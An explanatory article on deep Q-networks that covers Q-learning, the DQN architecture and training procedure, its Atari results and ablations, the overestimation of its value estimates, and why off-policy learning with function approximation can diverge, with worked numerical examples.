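# Deep Q-networks: instability, overestimation and double Q-learning

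## What does a value-based agent learn?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Nobody shows it the correct action. In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis, the agent estimates how much reward each available action will bring in the long run and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that supplies those estimates. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such networks to play video games using only the screen image and the score. Because of the way the estimates are learned, training can become unstable and the estimates tend to be too high.

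### Rewards, returns and policies

At each time step the agent observes a state *s*, which describes its situation, and chooses an action *a*. It then receives a reward *r*, a single number, and moves to a next state *s′*. In a video game the state might be the recent screen images, the action a joystick movement, and the reward the points scored in that step. The standard mathematical model, a Markov decision process, assumes that the next state and reward can be random but that their probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

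The agent's goal is a high total reward over time. This total, the return, usually gives less weight to rewards that arrive later:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. A reward that comes ten steps after the next one is weighted at about 35% when γ = 0.9 and about 90% when γ = 0.99. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite. An agent that earned a reward of 1 on every step forever would have a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. If no reward in a task exceeds 1, any estimate of the return above 1/(1 − γ) must be wrong.

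A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may fix one action for each state or give each action a probability. The action value, or Q-value, of action *a* in state *s* is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking *a* in *s* and then following a given policy.

The value of a state depends on the policy the agent follows. In one example, an agent moves one square at a time on a five-by-five grid and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. Two special squares give rewards of 10 and 5 points, and each then moves the agent to another square. The 10-point square is in the top row and sends the agent to the bottom row. If γ is 0.9 and the agent moves at random, the 10-point square has a value of 8.8. This is less than its reward because the agent lands at the bottom edge and will probably bump into it. Under the best possible policy, the same square has a value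 of 24.4 because the agent goes straight back up and collects the 10 points repeatedly.

The optimal action values, written Q∗(s, a), are the highest action values that any policy can achieve. An agent that knew them could act optimally by following the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest value in each state. It would not need a model of how the world works, because the values already account for everything that happens later. A value-based agent therefore learns estimates of Q∗ and derives its policy from them, rather than learning a policy directly.

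### The Bellman equation and Q-learning

The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Applied to the optimal values, this gives the Bellman optimality equation:

Q∗(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q∗(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over possible rewards and next states, and the maximum is taken over all actions *a′* available in the next state. The value of an action is, on average, the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best next action.

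Someone who knew the probabilities of every transition could solve these equations, one for each pair of state and action. An agent usually does not know them. Q-learning gets around this by using what actually happens. In its simplest, tabular form the agent keeps a table with one entry for each state and action, and after every step it moves one entry a little toward a target:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

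Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ target − Q(s, a) ]

The step size α (alpha) sets how far the entry moves toward the target. Suppose the table holds Q(s, a) = 2. The agent takes action *a*, receives a reward of 1 and lands in a state where the best action has an estimated value of 5. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the old estimate is 3.5 too low. With α = 0.1, the agent corrects a tenth of the gap, and the new value is 2 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.35. If the same thing happens again, the entry moves to 2.665. The steps are small because a single reward or next state may be unrepresentative, and many small steps average out the random variation.

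The 5 in this calculation is another entry in the same table, not something the agent observed, and early in training it may be little more than its arbitrary initial value. Updating one value estimate toward a target that contains another is called bootstrapping. The agent could instead wait until the game ends and use the return it actually received. This avoids relying on other estimates, but it is slower and noisier, because each target includes a whole game's worth of chance events. Bootstrapping lets the agent learn after every step, but an error in one estimate spreads to the estimates that depend on it.

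Q-learning is also off-policy, meaning that it learns the values of one policy from data generated by another. Its target is calculated as if the agent will next take the greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value. The agent may do something else, and often should, because an agent that always takes the greedy action never finds out whether the others are better. A common compromise is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε (epsilon) and the greedy action otherwise.

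In a textbook example, an agent has to cross a grid from start to goal along the edge of a cliff. It loses 1 point per step and 100 for falling off, which also sends it back to the start. With ε = 0.1, Q-learning finds the values of the shortest path, which runs right along the edge, and the agent keeps falling off during training because one move in ten is random. Sarsa, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, bootstraps from the action the agent takes next. It settles on a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training. Q-learning collects less because its values are correct for a greedy agent, not for one that still makes random moves. If ε shrinks gradually to zero, both methods end up on the optimal path.

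### When the estimates become correct

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the entries in the table converge to the optimal action values with probability 1. The proof needs these conditions:

- The task is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and the rewards are bounded.
- The discount factor is below 1, or every game is certain to end eventually.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
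- The step sizes for each entry shrink, but not too fast: their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on qualifies. A constant 0.1 does not.
- The values sit in a lookup table.

Watkins and Dayan's proof turns the agent's experience into a card game. Each card records the state, action, reward and next state of one step, and the cards are stacked with the latest on top. To take an action, a player searches down the deck for a card with the same state and action, then flips a coin weighted by the step size. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below it. On tails, the player keeps searching, and receives the initial table entry on reaching the bottom. The Q-learning estimates after *n* steps are exactly the optimal values of this game with *n* cards. As the deck grows,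 the game becomes more like the real task, and its optimal values approach those of the real task.

The theorem does not depend on the order of the steps, so a tabular agent can learn from disconnected pieces of experience. Deep Q-networks use the same freedom when they train on stored experience in random order. But the guarantee applies only in the limit and does not bound how wrong the table can be after a million steps. It also depends on storing the values in a table. Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other ways of representing them.

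### From a table to a network

That warning matters because tables do not scale. An Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels and 128 possible colors, so the number of possible images has about 70,000 digits. A game produces only a tiny share of them, but still far too many for an agent to try every action repeatedly in each one. A table also cannot generalize, so what the agent learns about one screen does not change its estimate for a nearly identical screen.

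The usual remedy is function approximation, which computes values from shared parameters instead of storing one table entry per state and action. The estimate becomes Q(s, a; θ), where θ is the set of parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. There are far fewer parameters than states, so each update changes the estimates for many states at once.

Training then looks like ordinary regression. The agent computes the target as before and adjusts the parameters to shrink the squared difference between target and prediction:

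θ ← θ + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ) − Q(s, a; θ) ] · ∇Q(s, a; θ)

The last factor, the gradient, measures how much the prediction Q(s, a; θ) changes with each parameter. Mnih and colleagues point out that the target also depends on the parameters, unlike in ordinary regression, where the targets are fixed data. The update still treats the target as a constant, so it follows only part of the true gradient and is called a semi-gradient update.

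A model with a single weight *w* illustrates the consequence. Each estimate is *w* times a fixed number, which is 1 for the current state and action and 2.5 for the best next action. If *w* starts at 2, the estimates are 2 and 5, as in the earlier example. The target is again 5.5, and the update raises both *w* and the current estimate to 2.35, as in the table. But the next state's estimate uses the same weight, so it rises from 5 to 5.875 although the agent has learned nothing new about that state. The target is now about 6.29, and the gap between it and the current estimate has grown from 3.5 to 3.94.

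In this example, following the full gradient would shrink the gap to about 2.95 by lowering *w* to about 1.56. This lowers the next state's estimated value so that it agrees better with the old estimate for the current state, although nothing that happened supports that change. Semi-gradient updates are standard because they typically learn faster. They converge reliably in some important cases, such as linear functions trained on-policy, but the estimates can diverge in other cases.

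Unlike value-based methods, policy-gradient methods choose actions without using action values. They give the policy its own parameters, such as those of a network that outputs a probability for each action, and adjust them in the direction that raises the expected return. They can learn how much to explore, and they handle continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot joint, where finding the maximum over all actions is awkward. In their basic form they learn from complete returns, which makes them noisy and slow, so many also train a value function. This combination is called actor–critic. Value-based methods like Q-learning suit tasks with a modest number of distinct actions, and they can reuse old data because they are off-policy.

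### Backgammon and Atari

Researchers had combined neural networks with bootstrapping long before 2013. Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, described in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995), used a small network to estimate the chance of winning from a position and learned by playing against itself. After about 300,000 games, with almost no built-in knowledge of backgammon, the first version played about as well as the best earlier programs, one of which had learned from expert moves. Later versions added hand-designed features and looked a few moves ahead. Version 1.0 lost to strong human players by 13 points over 51 games, and version 3.0 beat a strong player by 6 points over 20 games.

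Attempts to repeat TD-Gammon's success in chess, Go and checkers went less well. According to Mnih and colleagues, many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force the program to explore and make the value of a position change smoothly. TD-Gammon also estimated the values of positions rather than actions and learned on-policy from its own games, so it avoided the difficulties of off-policy learning. Other work showed that Q-learning with nonlinear function approximation could diverge, and most of the field turned to linear functions, which had better convergence guarantees. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that before 2013 neural networks were generally considered too slow and too inaccurate for games, and that many master's theses had confirmed this.

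*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced a new way to test such methods, a software interface to hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. The games were designed to challenge people, and they differ so widely that a method that does well on many of them is unlikely to owe its success to one game's quirks. The agent sees the screen, chooses among at most 18 joystick actions and receives the change in score as its reward. Points may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned them. A single image also doesn't show things like which way a ball is moving, so the agent needs a history of images to know its situation.

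Scores in different games are not comparable, since a good result may be 20 points in one and 20,000 in another. Researchers therefore often report a human-normalized score:

human-normalized score = 100% × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%. If random play scores 100 points in some game, the tester 1,100 and the agent 600, the agent is at 50%. This compares the agent with one tester's results under particular conditions, not with the best human play. The percentage can also mislead when the tester barely beats random play. If the tester had scored only 110, the agent's 600 points would be 5,000%, and one such game can dominate an average over dozens. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, also found that researchers were evaluating agents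 on the games in many different ways, so percentages from two papers are not always comparable.

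## How does the deep Q-network work, and what did it achieve?

Mnih and colleagues tested the first version of the deep Q-network on seven Atari games in 2013. In 2015, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, they presented a second version with a larger network and a separate copy of that network for computing targets, and tested it on 49 games. Researchers usually mean this second version when they write DQN.

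### From the screen to the action values

The Atari 2600 draws 60 images a second. The agent looks at every fourth one and repeats its last action in between, so it makes 15 decisions a second. Running the game takes far less computation than running the network, so this lets the agent play about four times as many games in the same time. Frame skipping can also hide objects. The lasers in Space Invaders blink at a rate that makes them invisible to an agent that sees every fourth frame, so in 2013 Mnih and his co-workers used every third frame for that game.

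Before an image reaches the network, the program combines it with the previous frame by keeping the higher value of each pixel. This is necessary because the console can draw only a few moving objects at once, so some games show certain objects only in every second frame. The program then discards the color, shrinks the image from 210 × 160 to 84 × 84 pixels and stacks the four most recent images into one input.

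The stack of four images stands in for the state *s* and shows which way things are moving. Mnih and colleagues report that the algorithm also works with three or five images. The agent does not receive any earlier images.

The stack then passes through three convolutional layers. In each layer, a filter (a small grid of weights) slides across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to the edge of a ball does so wherever the ball is. The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at a time. After each hidden layer, the network sets negative results to zero.

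| Layer | Computation | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Four stacked images | 84 × 84 × 4 |
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters of 8 × 8, stride 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 filters of 4 × 4, stride 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 filters of 3 × 3, stride 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 |
| Fully connected | 512 units, each linked to all of the above | 512 |
| Output | One Q-value per action | 4 to 18 |

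The network has about 1.7 million weights, and about 1.6 million of them connect the last convolutional layer to the 512 units. The 2013 network had less than half as many weights, with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters followed by 256 units.

Some earlier designs took both the state and an action as input, so they had to run the network once for each action they compared. The deep Q-network has one output per action, so a single run gives all the Q-values and the agent picks the action with the largest. This only works when the list of actions is short. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a controller that must choose paths for hundreds of data flows at once, which has far too many combinations for one output each.

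Mnih and his co-workers trained a separate network from scratch for each of the 49 games, but used the same architecture, algorithm and settings for all of them. They chose the settings in an informal search on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider) and kept them for the other 44.

### How the agent learns

Training begins with a network whose weights are random, the online network, and an exact copy of it, the target network. The agent then repeats these steps:

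1. It chooses an action by ε-greedy exploration, using the Q-values of the online network. ε falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million steps and then stays there.
2. It plays the action and receives a reward and a new image. The program changes every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1.
3. It stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in the replay memory, with a note of whether the game ended. The memory holds the latest million transitions and overwrites the oldest.
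4. On every fourth step, it draws 32 stored transitions at random and computes a target for each with the target network.
5. It adjusts the weights of the online network to bring its predictions closer to those targets.
6. Every 10,000 steps, it copies the weights of the online network into the target network.

The target for one transition is

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

or simply y = r if the game ended at that step. Here θ⁻ stands for the weights of the target network, and γ is 0.99. The online network has weights θ, and each update takes a small step that reduces the loss

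L(θ) = E[ ( y − Q(s, a; θ) )² ]

where E is the average over transitions drawn at random from the replay memory. This is again a semi-gradient update, so only θ changes.

Suppose the agent received a reward of 1, the highest value in the target network for the next state is 5, and the online network predicts 4.2 for the action taken. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, so the error is 1.75. The 2015 version limits errors to between −1 and 1, so the update uses 1 instead. A very large error therefore changes the weights no more than a moderate one, and Mnih and colleagues found that this made training more stable. If the game had ended at that step, the target would be 1 and the update would lower the prediction. Forgetting to drop the second term of the target in this case is a common bug in DQN programs, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In games that show a life counter, Mnih and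 colleagues also treated the loss of a life as the end of the game during training.

The published descriptions are confusing about units. The 2015 paper gives the training length as 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. At 60 images a second, 38 days is about 200 million images, so the 50 million must be the agent's own steps, each covering four images. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), who reused the settings in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, confirm this reading. On the same basis, the replay memory covers about 18 hours of play, and the agent trains on each transition about eight times on average before overwriting it. The copying interval is less clear because the 2015 paper counts it in updates in one place and in steps in another, with four steps to an update. Van Hasselt and his co-workers put it at 10,000 steps.

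Clipping the rewards allowed the same settings to work in every game. Pong awards one point at a time, while other games award hundreds or thousands. Without clipping, the errors would differ in size just as much, so a learning rate that suited one game would be far too high or too low for another. But with clipping, the agent no longer learns to maximize the score. Its Q-values predict a discounted count of scoring events, so an agent that could hit either one 200-point target or two 10-point targets in the same time would learn to prefer the two. Clipping applies only during training, and the published results are the actual game scores. Clipping also caps the true Q-values at 100.

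### What replay and the target network are for

Mnih and colleagues named three causes of instability in Q-learning with a neural network: successive observations are strongly correlated, small changes in the Q-values can change the policy and therefore the data, and the targets are correlated with the predictions. Experience replay addresses the first two.

Successive screens of a game are nearly identical, so an agent that learned from each step as it happened would train on almost the same situation many times in a row. Those updates would also change its estimates for other situations, because all situations share the same weights. The deep Q-network instead stores a million transitions and trains on random batches of them, so each batch contains moments from many different plays of the game.

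The second cause is a feedback loop. If the agent rates moving left as the best action, it will spend most of its time on the left side of the screen and train mostly on what it sees there. If a small update then makes moving right look better, the training data switch sides too. The agent could get stuck with a poor policy, or its values could diverge. Replay averages the data over many past versions of the policy, so the data change slowly. But most of the stored actions come from older policies, which is why Mnih and his co-workers chose Q-learning, an off-policy method.

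The target network addresses the third cause. In the one-weight example of the previous section, the target climbed from 5.5 to 6.29 after a single update. Something similar happens in a game, because successive screens look alike. If a frozen copy of the network computed the target, it would stay at 5.5 until the next copying step, and the prediction could catch up with it. Copying then moves the target all at once, so the feedback still occurs, but more slowly. The copying interval is a compromise, because the agent would learn nothing new from a target that never changed. In tests on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a tenfold longer interval lowered DQN's average result by about 23%.

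The 2013 version had experience replay but no separate target network. The loss function in that paper holds the previous iteration's weights fixed, but the pseudocode computes each target with the current weights, so the targets change with every update.

Experience replay and the target network both had precedents. By 1993, Long-Ji Lin had combined Q-learning, replay and a simple neural network, though with a compact description of the state instead of screen images. Martin Riedmiller's neural fitted Q-iteration, from 2005, also computed its targets from earlier weights, but it trained a network from scratch hundreds of times, which was too slow for large networks. In his lecture *DQN and Atari Games* (2025), Ron Parr of Duke University describes replay and the target network as steps toward neural fitted Q-iteration.

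### The results of 2013 and 2015

The 2013 agents trained for 10 million frames, a fifth of the number used later. The table compares their average scores with those of random play, the better of two earlier learning methods, and a human expert who had practiced each game for about two hours. The earlier methods used linear functions of largely hand-designed features.

| Game | Random | Best linear method | DQN (2013) | Human | DQN, human-normalized |
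|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

DQN beat the linear methods on all seven games and the human player on three. Mnih and colleagues described its play on Beam Rider as close to human, a generous description given its normalized score of 53%. They attributed the weak results on Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders to the long-term strategies these games require. They claimed the best results to date on six of the seven games, excluding Space Invaders because an evolutionary method had scored 1,720 points in its best single game, compared with 1,075 in DQN's best. That method found one fixed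 sequence of moves that exploited the game, whereas DQN was tested with 5% random moves.

The 2015 tests covered 49 games. Each agent played 30 times, for up to five minutes each, again with 5% random moves. Each run began with a random number of idle moves, so the agent could not rely on a single memorized opening. For comparison, a professional games tester played without sound, could not pause or save, and had about two hours of practice on each game.

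DQN scored higher than the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On 29 it reached more than 75% of the human score, the threshold that Mnih and colleagues chose for play at a human level. The full list of scores, which van Hasselt and colleagues reprinted, has DQN ahead of the tester on 23 games and below a fifth of the human level on eight. The median over all 49 games is 93.5% and the mean is 241.1%. These nine games cover the range:

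| Game | Random | Human | DQN (2015) | DQN, human-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Tennis | −23.8 | −8.9 | −2.5 | 143% |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,652 | 1,976 | 121% |
| Enduro | 0 | 310 | 302 | 97% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 20,182 | 5,286 | 26% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 3% |
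| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

DQN's percentage in Video Pinball is so high partly because the human tester scored only about 1,000 points more than random play. In Tennis, DQN reached 143% of the human level but still had a negative score, meaning it lost more than it won against the computer opponent.

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, DQN learned to dig a tunnel around one side of the wall and send the ball behind it, where it destroys many bricks without further help. DQN did badly on Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, ropes and enemies in which the player must cross a room and fetch a key before scoring anything. An agent that explores by making occasional random moves almost never gets that far. If it never sees a reward, all its targets are built from zero rewards and its own estimates, so it can't tell good moves from bad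 ones. Later Q-learning agents that were also rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations passed the human score on this game.

Others reproduced the results, at least on the games they tried. In *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), an independent implementation trained for the same 50 million steps scored 19.7 on Pong (the original scored 18.9), 339 on Breakout (originally 401) and 6,309 on Seaquest (originally 5,286). Its developers attributed the differences to the optimization algorithm and the learning rate. They followed the original evaluation procedure and reported the score of the best network saved during training, not the last one, so the scores do not show whether the agent got worse afterwards.

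### Which parts mattered

Mnih and his co-workers also trained agents with replay or the target network switched off, and one with a single linear layer in place of the convolutional network. Each run lasted 10 million frames. For each setting, the team tried three learning rates and reported the highest average score from any evaluation. Brunskill's *Lecture 6* (2022), from a Stanford course, gives rounded results, and the numbers in Parr's lecture match them to within a point.

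| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both (DQN) | Linear, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 | 3 |
| Enduro | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 | 62 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 | 2,345 |
| Seaquest | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 | 656 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 | 301 |

The network without either addition learned very little. It scored 1,453 points on River Raid, barely more than the 1,339 of random play, and 3 points on Breakout, close to the random score of 1.7.

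Replay made the bigger difference on four of the five games. It raised the score about 80-fold on Breakout and 29-fold on Enduro, and roughly tripled it on River Raid and Space Invaders. Kumaran and Hassabis, two of the DQN researchers, wrote in *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) that performance deteriorated severely without replay. However, the test cannot separate replay's effects, because an agent without replay loses both the mixing of the data and the chance to train on each transition several times.

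The target network's contribution varied more. When added to replay, it raised the score by about 20% on Enduro and 30% on Breakout and Space Invaders, nearly doubled it on River Raid, and raised it 3.5-fold on Seaquest. Seaquest is also the only game on which the target network alone did better than replay alone, by 1,003 to 823. Each setting has only one score, taken from the best point in a short run, so a gap that small could be luck, but the 80-fold difference on Breakout is too large to be.

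The linear agent had both replay and a target network, so the fair comparison is with the full DQN, which scored about three to four times as much on River Raid, Seaquest and Space Invaders, 16 times as much on Enduro and about 100 times as much on Breakout. Brunskill instead compares the linear agent with the deep network without replay or a target network, which scored lower on three of the five games, and remarks that a deep network on its own sometimes hurt performance. The Enduro scores here are higher than in the main results because these test games had no five-minute limit.

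### What rising Q-values can and cannot show

The average game score is a noisy measure of training progress because a small change in the network's weights can send the agent to quite different parts of a game. Mnih and colleagues therefore added a second measure in 2013. Before training, they collected a fixed set of states by playing at random. During training, they took the network's highest Q-value in each of those states and averaged them.

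On Breakout and Seaquest the scores were noisy, but the average Q-value rose smoothly. The other five games gave similar curves, and the values did not diverge in any of the experiments. Mnih and his co-workers took this as a sign that their method trains large networks stably, even though no theory guarantees it. In 2015 they plotted the same two measures for Space Invaders and Seaquest and again described the training as stable.

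The curves do rule out runaway values, which would soon have passed 100, the most that clipped rewards allow. The averages plotted in 2015 stay below about 11. There is also some evidence that the values follow what happens in a game. In one Pong sequence from the 2015 paper, all actions have a value of about 0.7 while the ball approaches. As the ball gets close, the value of moving up stays high and the value of moving down falls to −0.9, because moving down would miss the ball and lose a point. In Breakout, the predicted value rises from about 17 to 21 when the agent is about to break through the wall, and to more than 23 once it has.

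None of this shows that the predictions are accurate. The network is trained toward targets that consist largely of its own earlier predictions, so an error common to all of them barely changes the gap between target and prediction. Suppose every Q-value is 2 too high. Every target is then 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 too high, and the gap is off by only 0.02. Training would look nearly finished, and the updates would correct the mistake very slowly. A uniform error would not change which action the agent prefers, but an error that is larger for some actions than for others could. A smooth upward curve would be expected whether the agent was getting better or its estimates were drifting upward.

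One can check DQN's value predictions by letting the trained agent play on from a state, adding up the discounted rewards it collects, and comparing the sum with the prediction. Van Hasselt and colleagues did this in 2016 and found that the predictions were too high in all 49 games, by widely varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the predictions rose while the scores fell.

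## Why can Q-learning with a neural network become unstable, and how often does it?

DQN's predictions were too high in all 49 games, yet most of its agents learned to play well. Q-learning can also fail in a worse way, called divergence, in which each update moves the estimates further from the truth and they keep growing even if every reward is zero. Divergence becomes possible when a method combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, as DQN does. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, call this combination the deadly triad.

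### Why it takes all three

When states share weights and targets contain estimates, an update can raise its own target, as in the one-weight example of the first section. This need not be serious, because if the agent goes on to the next state and updates that one too, that update pulls the inflated estimate back down.

Off-policy learning can remove this correction. The replay memory may contain few examples of the greedy action used in the target, so the agent rarely checks its estimate of that action's value against actual outcomes.

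Taking away any one part of the triad makes learning safer. Without function approximation, the agent stores its values in a table, and Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof applies. Without bootstrapping, the targets are returns the agent collected, which don't change with the weights, so training is ordinary regression. Without off-policy learning, bootstrapping converges for linear functions, as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997. Their guarantee does not extend to neural networks. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, point out that learning with nonlinear functions can diverge even on-policy.

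### Two states and one weight

A 1997 example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy reduces the problem to two states, A and B. A always leads to B, and every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is zero. In the original, B leads back to itself until the episode happens to end. In the simpler version in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), B leads to itself forever. There is only one action, so the target involves no maximum. A single weight *w* determines both estimated values, which are *w* for A and 2*w* for B. Both estimates are exactly right when *w* is 0.

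Suppose the agent updates only A. The prediction is *w* and the target is 0 + γ · 2*w*, so each update changes the weight by

Δw = α(2γ − 1)w

If γ is above 1/2, this change has the same sign as *w*, so every update moves *w* further from zero. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update multiplies *w* by 1.098. Starting from 1, *w* reaches 2.5 after ten updates and about 11,500 after 100, although the agent has never received a reward. A smaller step size only delays the growth. With α = 0.01, *w* reaches 11,500 after about 960 updates.

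An on-policy agent would update each state as often as it visits it. It passes through A once and then stays in B, where the prediction is 2*w* and the target, γ · 2*w*, is slightly lower. Changing *w* by one unit changes B's value by two, so an update for B changes the weight by

Δw = −4α(1 − γ)w

which lowers *w* by 0.4%. It takes 24 of these updates to cancel one update for A. An agent that stays in B soon makes them, and *w* shrinks to zero. Updating both states equally often would not be enough. The two changes then add up to α(6γ − 5)*w*, and *w* still grows if γ is above 5/6.

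Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* that a target network slows the growth but does not stop it. The target stays at 1.98w⁻, where w⁻ is the frozen copy of the weight, and *w* climbs toward it and levels off. When the agent next copies the weight, w⁻ takes this higher value, so each round of copying can multiply the weight by up to 2γ, or 1.98. If the agent copies the weight every 100 updates, *w* needs 14 copies, or 1,400 updates, to grow 11,500-fold.

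### Baird's counterexample

Leemon Baird published a larger example in 1995 that researchers still use as a standard test. The usual version has seven states, zero rewards and γ = 0.99. From every state, one action leads to the seventh state and the other leads to one of the other six at random. The agent chooses actions so that it visits all seven states equally often, but it tries to learn the values of a policy that always goes to the seventh state and stays there.

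The estimates are linear in eight weights. Each of the six outer states has the value 2wᵢ + w₈, with its own weight wᵢ, and the seventh state has the value w₇ + 2w₈. When w₈ is large, the target for an outer state is close to 2w₈, which is more than the prediction, so the update raises wᵢ and w₈. Each unit added to w₈ raises the seventh state's value by two, so the targets rise as well. Updates for the seventh state lower w₈, and an agent that followed the policy it was learning about would make them all the time. Here only one update in seven is for that state, and the weights diverge.

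Eight weights can give seven states any values, including the correct ones, so the divergence does not come from a model that is too simple. This also explains why a target network helps here but not in the two-state example. Fellows and colleagues ran Baird's example with a step size of 0.01 and different copying intervals. The weights diverged when the target network copied them after every update, diverged more slowly when it copied them every 5 or 10 updates, and converged when it copied them every 500 or more.

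With that many updates, the online weights can fit the frozen targets almost exactly. Each copy then sets every state's value to 0.99 times the old value of the seventh state, as a table would, so the error shrinks by 1% each time. In the two-state example, fitting A's target exactly increases the error, because the single weight also sets B's value to nearly twice what it was. A target network can therefore stabilize training only if fitting each frozen target completely would be stable.

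### When a target network guarantees stability

Without a target network, the conditions for convergence are strict. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008) proves that Q-learning with linear functions and a fixed policy for collecting data converges if that policy is close enough to the greedy policy for all values of the weights. In every direction of the weights, the average squared features of the actions the agent takes must be more than 2γ² times those of the greedy actions. If the features have the same size for all actions, this is possible only when γ is below 1/√2, or about 0.71, whereas DQN uses 0.99. Melo and colleagues expected that their condition would "seldom be met in practice".

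Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) proved in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* that linear Q-learning with a target network converges even if the agent's behavior is far from greedy and changes during training. While the target network is nearly fixed, the online weights solve an ordinary least-squares problem, which has a stable solution. They add ridge regularization, a penalty that pulls the weights toward zero. This penalty ensures that the solution changes by less than the target network does, so successive solutions move closer together.

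Their proof needs several assumptions:

- The features are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and they are not too large.
- The agent keeps visiting every state and trying every action, and its action probabilities change smoothly as the values change. Greedy choices that flip abruptly do not qualify.
- The target network moves a small fraction of the way toward the online weights at each step, instead of copying them at intervals. All step sizes shrink over time, and the target network's shrink faster.
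- Two caps limit how large the weights in the target network's update can become.

The method converges to a regularized solution, which can differ from the true values. In the two-state example, the penalty must be at least 0.98 times as strong as the pull toward the target, and in a task with nonzero values a penalty like that would distort the estimates badly. The penalty may often be unnecessary. On Baird's example, the version with a target network converged even without it, while standard linear Q-learning diverged even with a mild penalty. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a target network alone is enough in general.

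Fellows and colleagues analyzed DQN's periodic copying of weights to the target network, but for estimating the values of a fixed policy, where the target contains no maximum. They found that copying at fixed intervals does not help if the step sizes shrink to zero, because a few tiny updates toward a frozen target amount to one slightly larger ordinary update. This is consistent with the result of Zhang and colleagues, whose target network slows down relative to the online weights as training goes on.

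With a constant step size, enough updates per copy guarantee stability if the samples are independent, the step size is small enough, and the loss for each frozen target curves upward in every direction of the weights. Fitting each target completely must also be stable, and Fellows and colleagues showed that a suitable regularization can always ensure this without moving the solution. The estimates then settle into a region around the solution, and a smaller step size shrinks the region.

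Their formula also gives the number of updates needed per copy. In one plotted case, a complete fit shrinks the error to 85% of its previous size, a single ordinary update can increase it by half, and the step size is 0.1. The agent then needs 28 updates per copy if the curvature is at least 1 in every direction, and 275 if it can be as low as 0.1. The proof covers nonlinear functions, but large neural networks usually have directions in which the loss is flat, and the conditions are hard to check for a network the size of DQN's.

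*A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) showed that if some features are redundant, making more updates toward the same target can cause divergence unless the learning rate is also lowered. It also showed that stability with one update per target does not imply stability with complete fitting, or vice versa. These results also concern a fixed policy, and they cover only linear functions.

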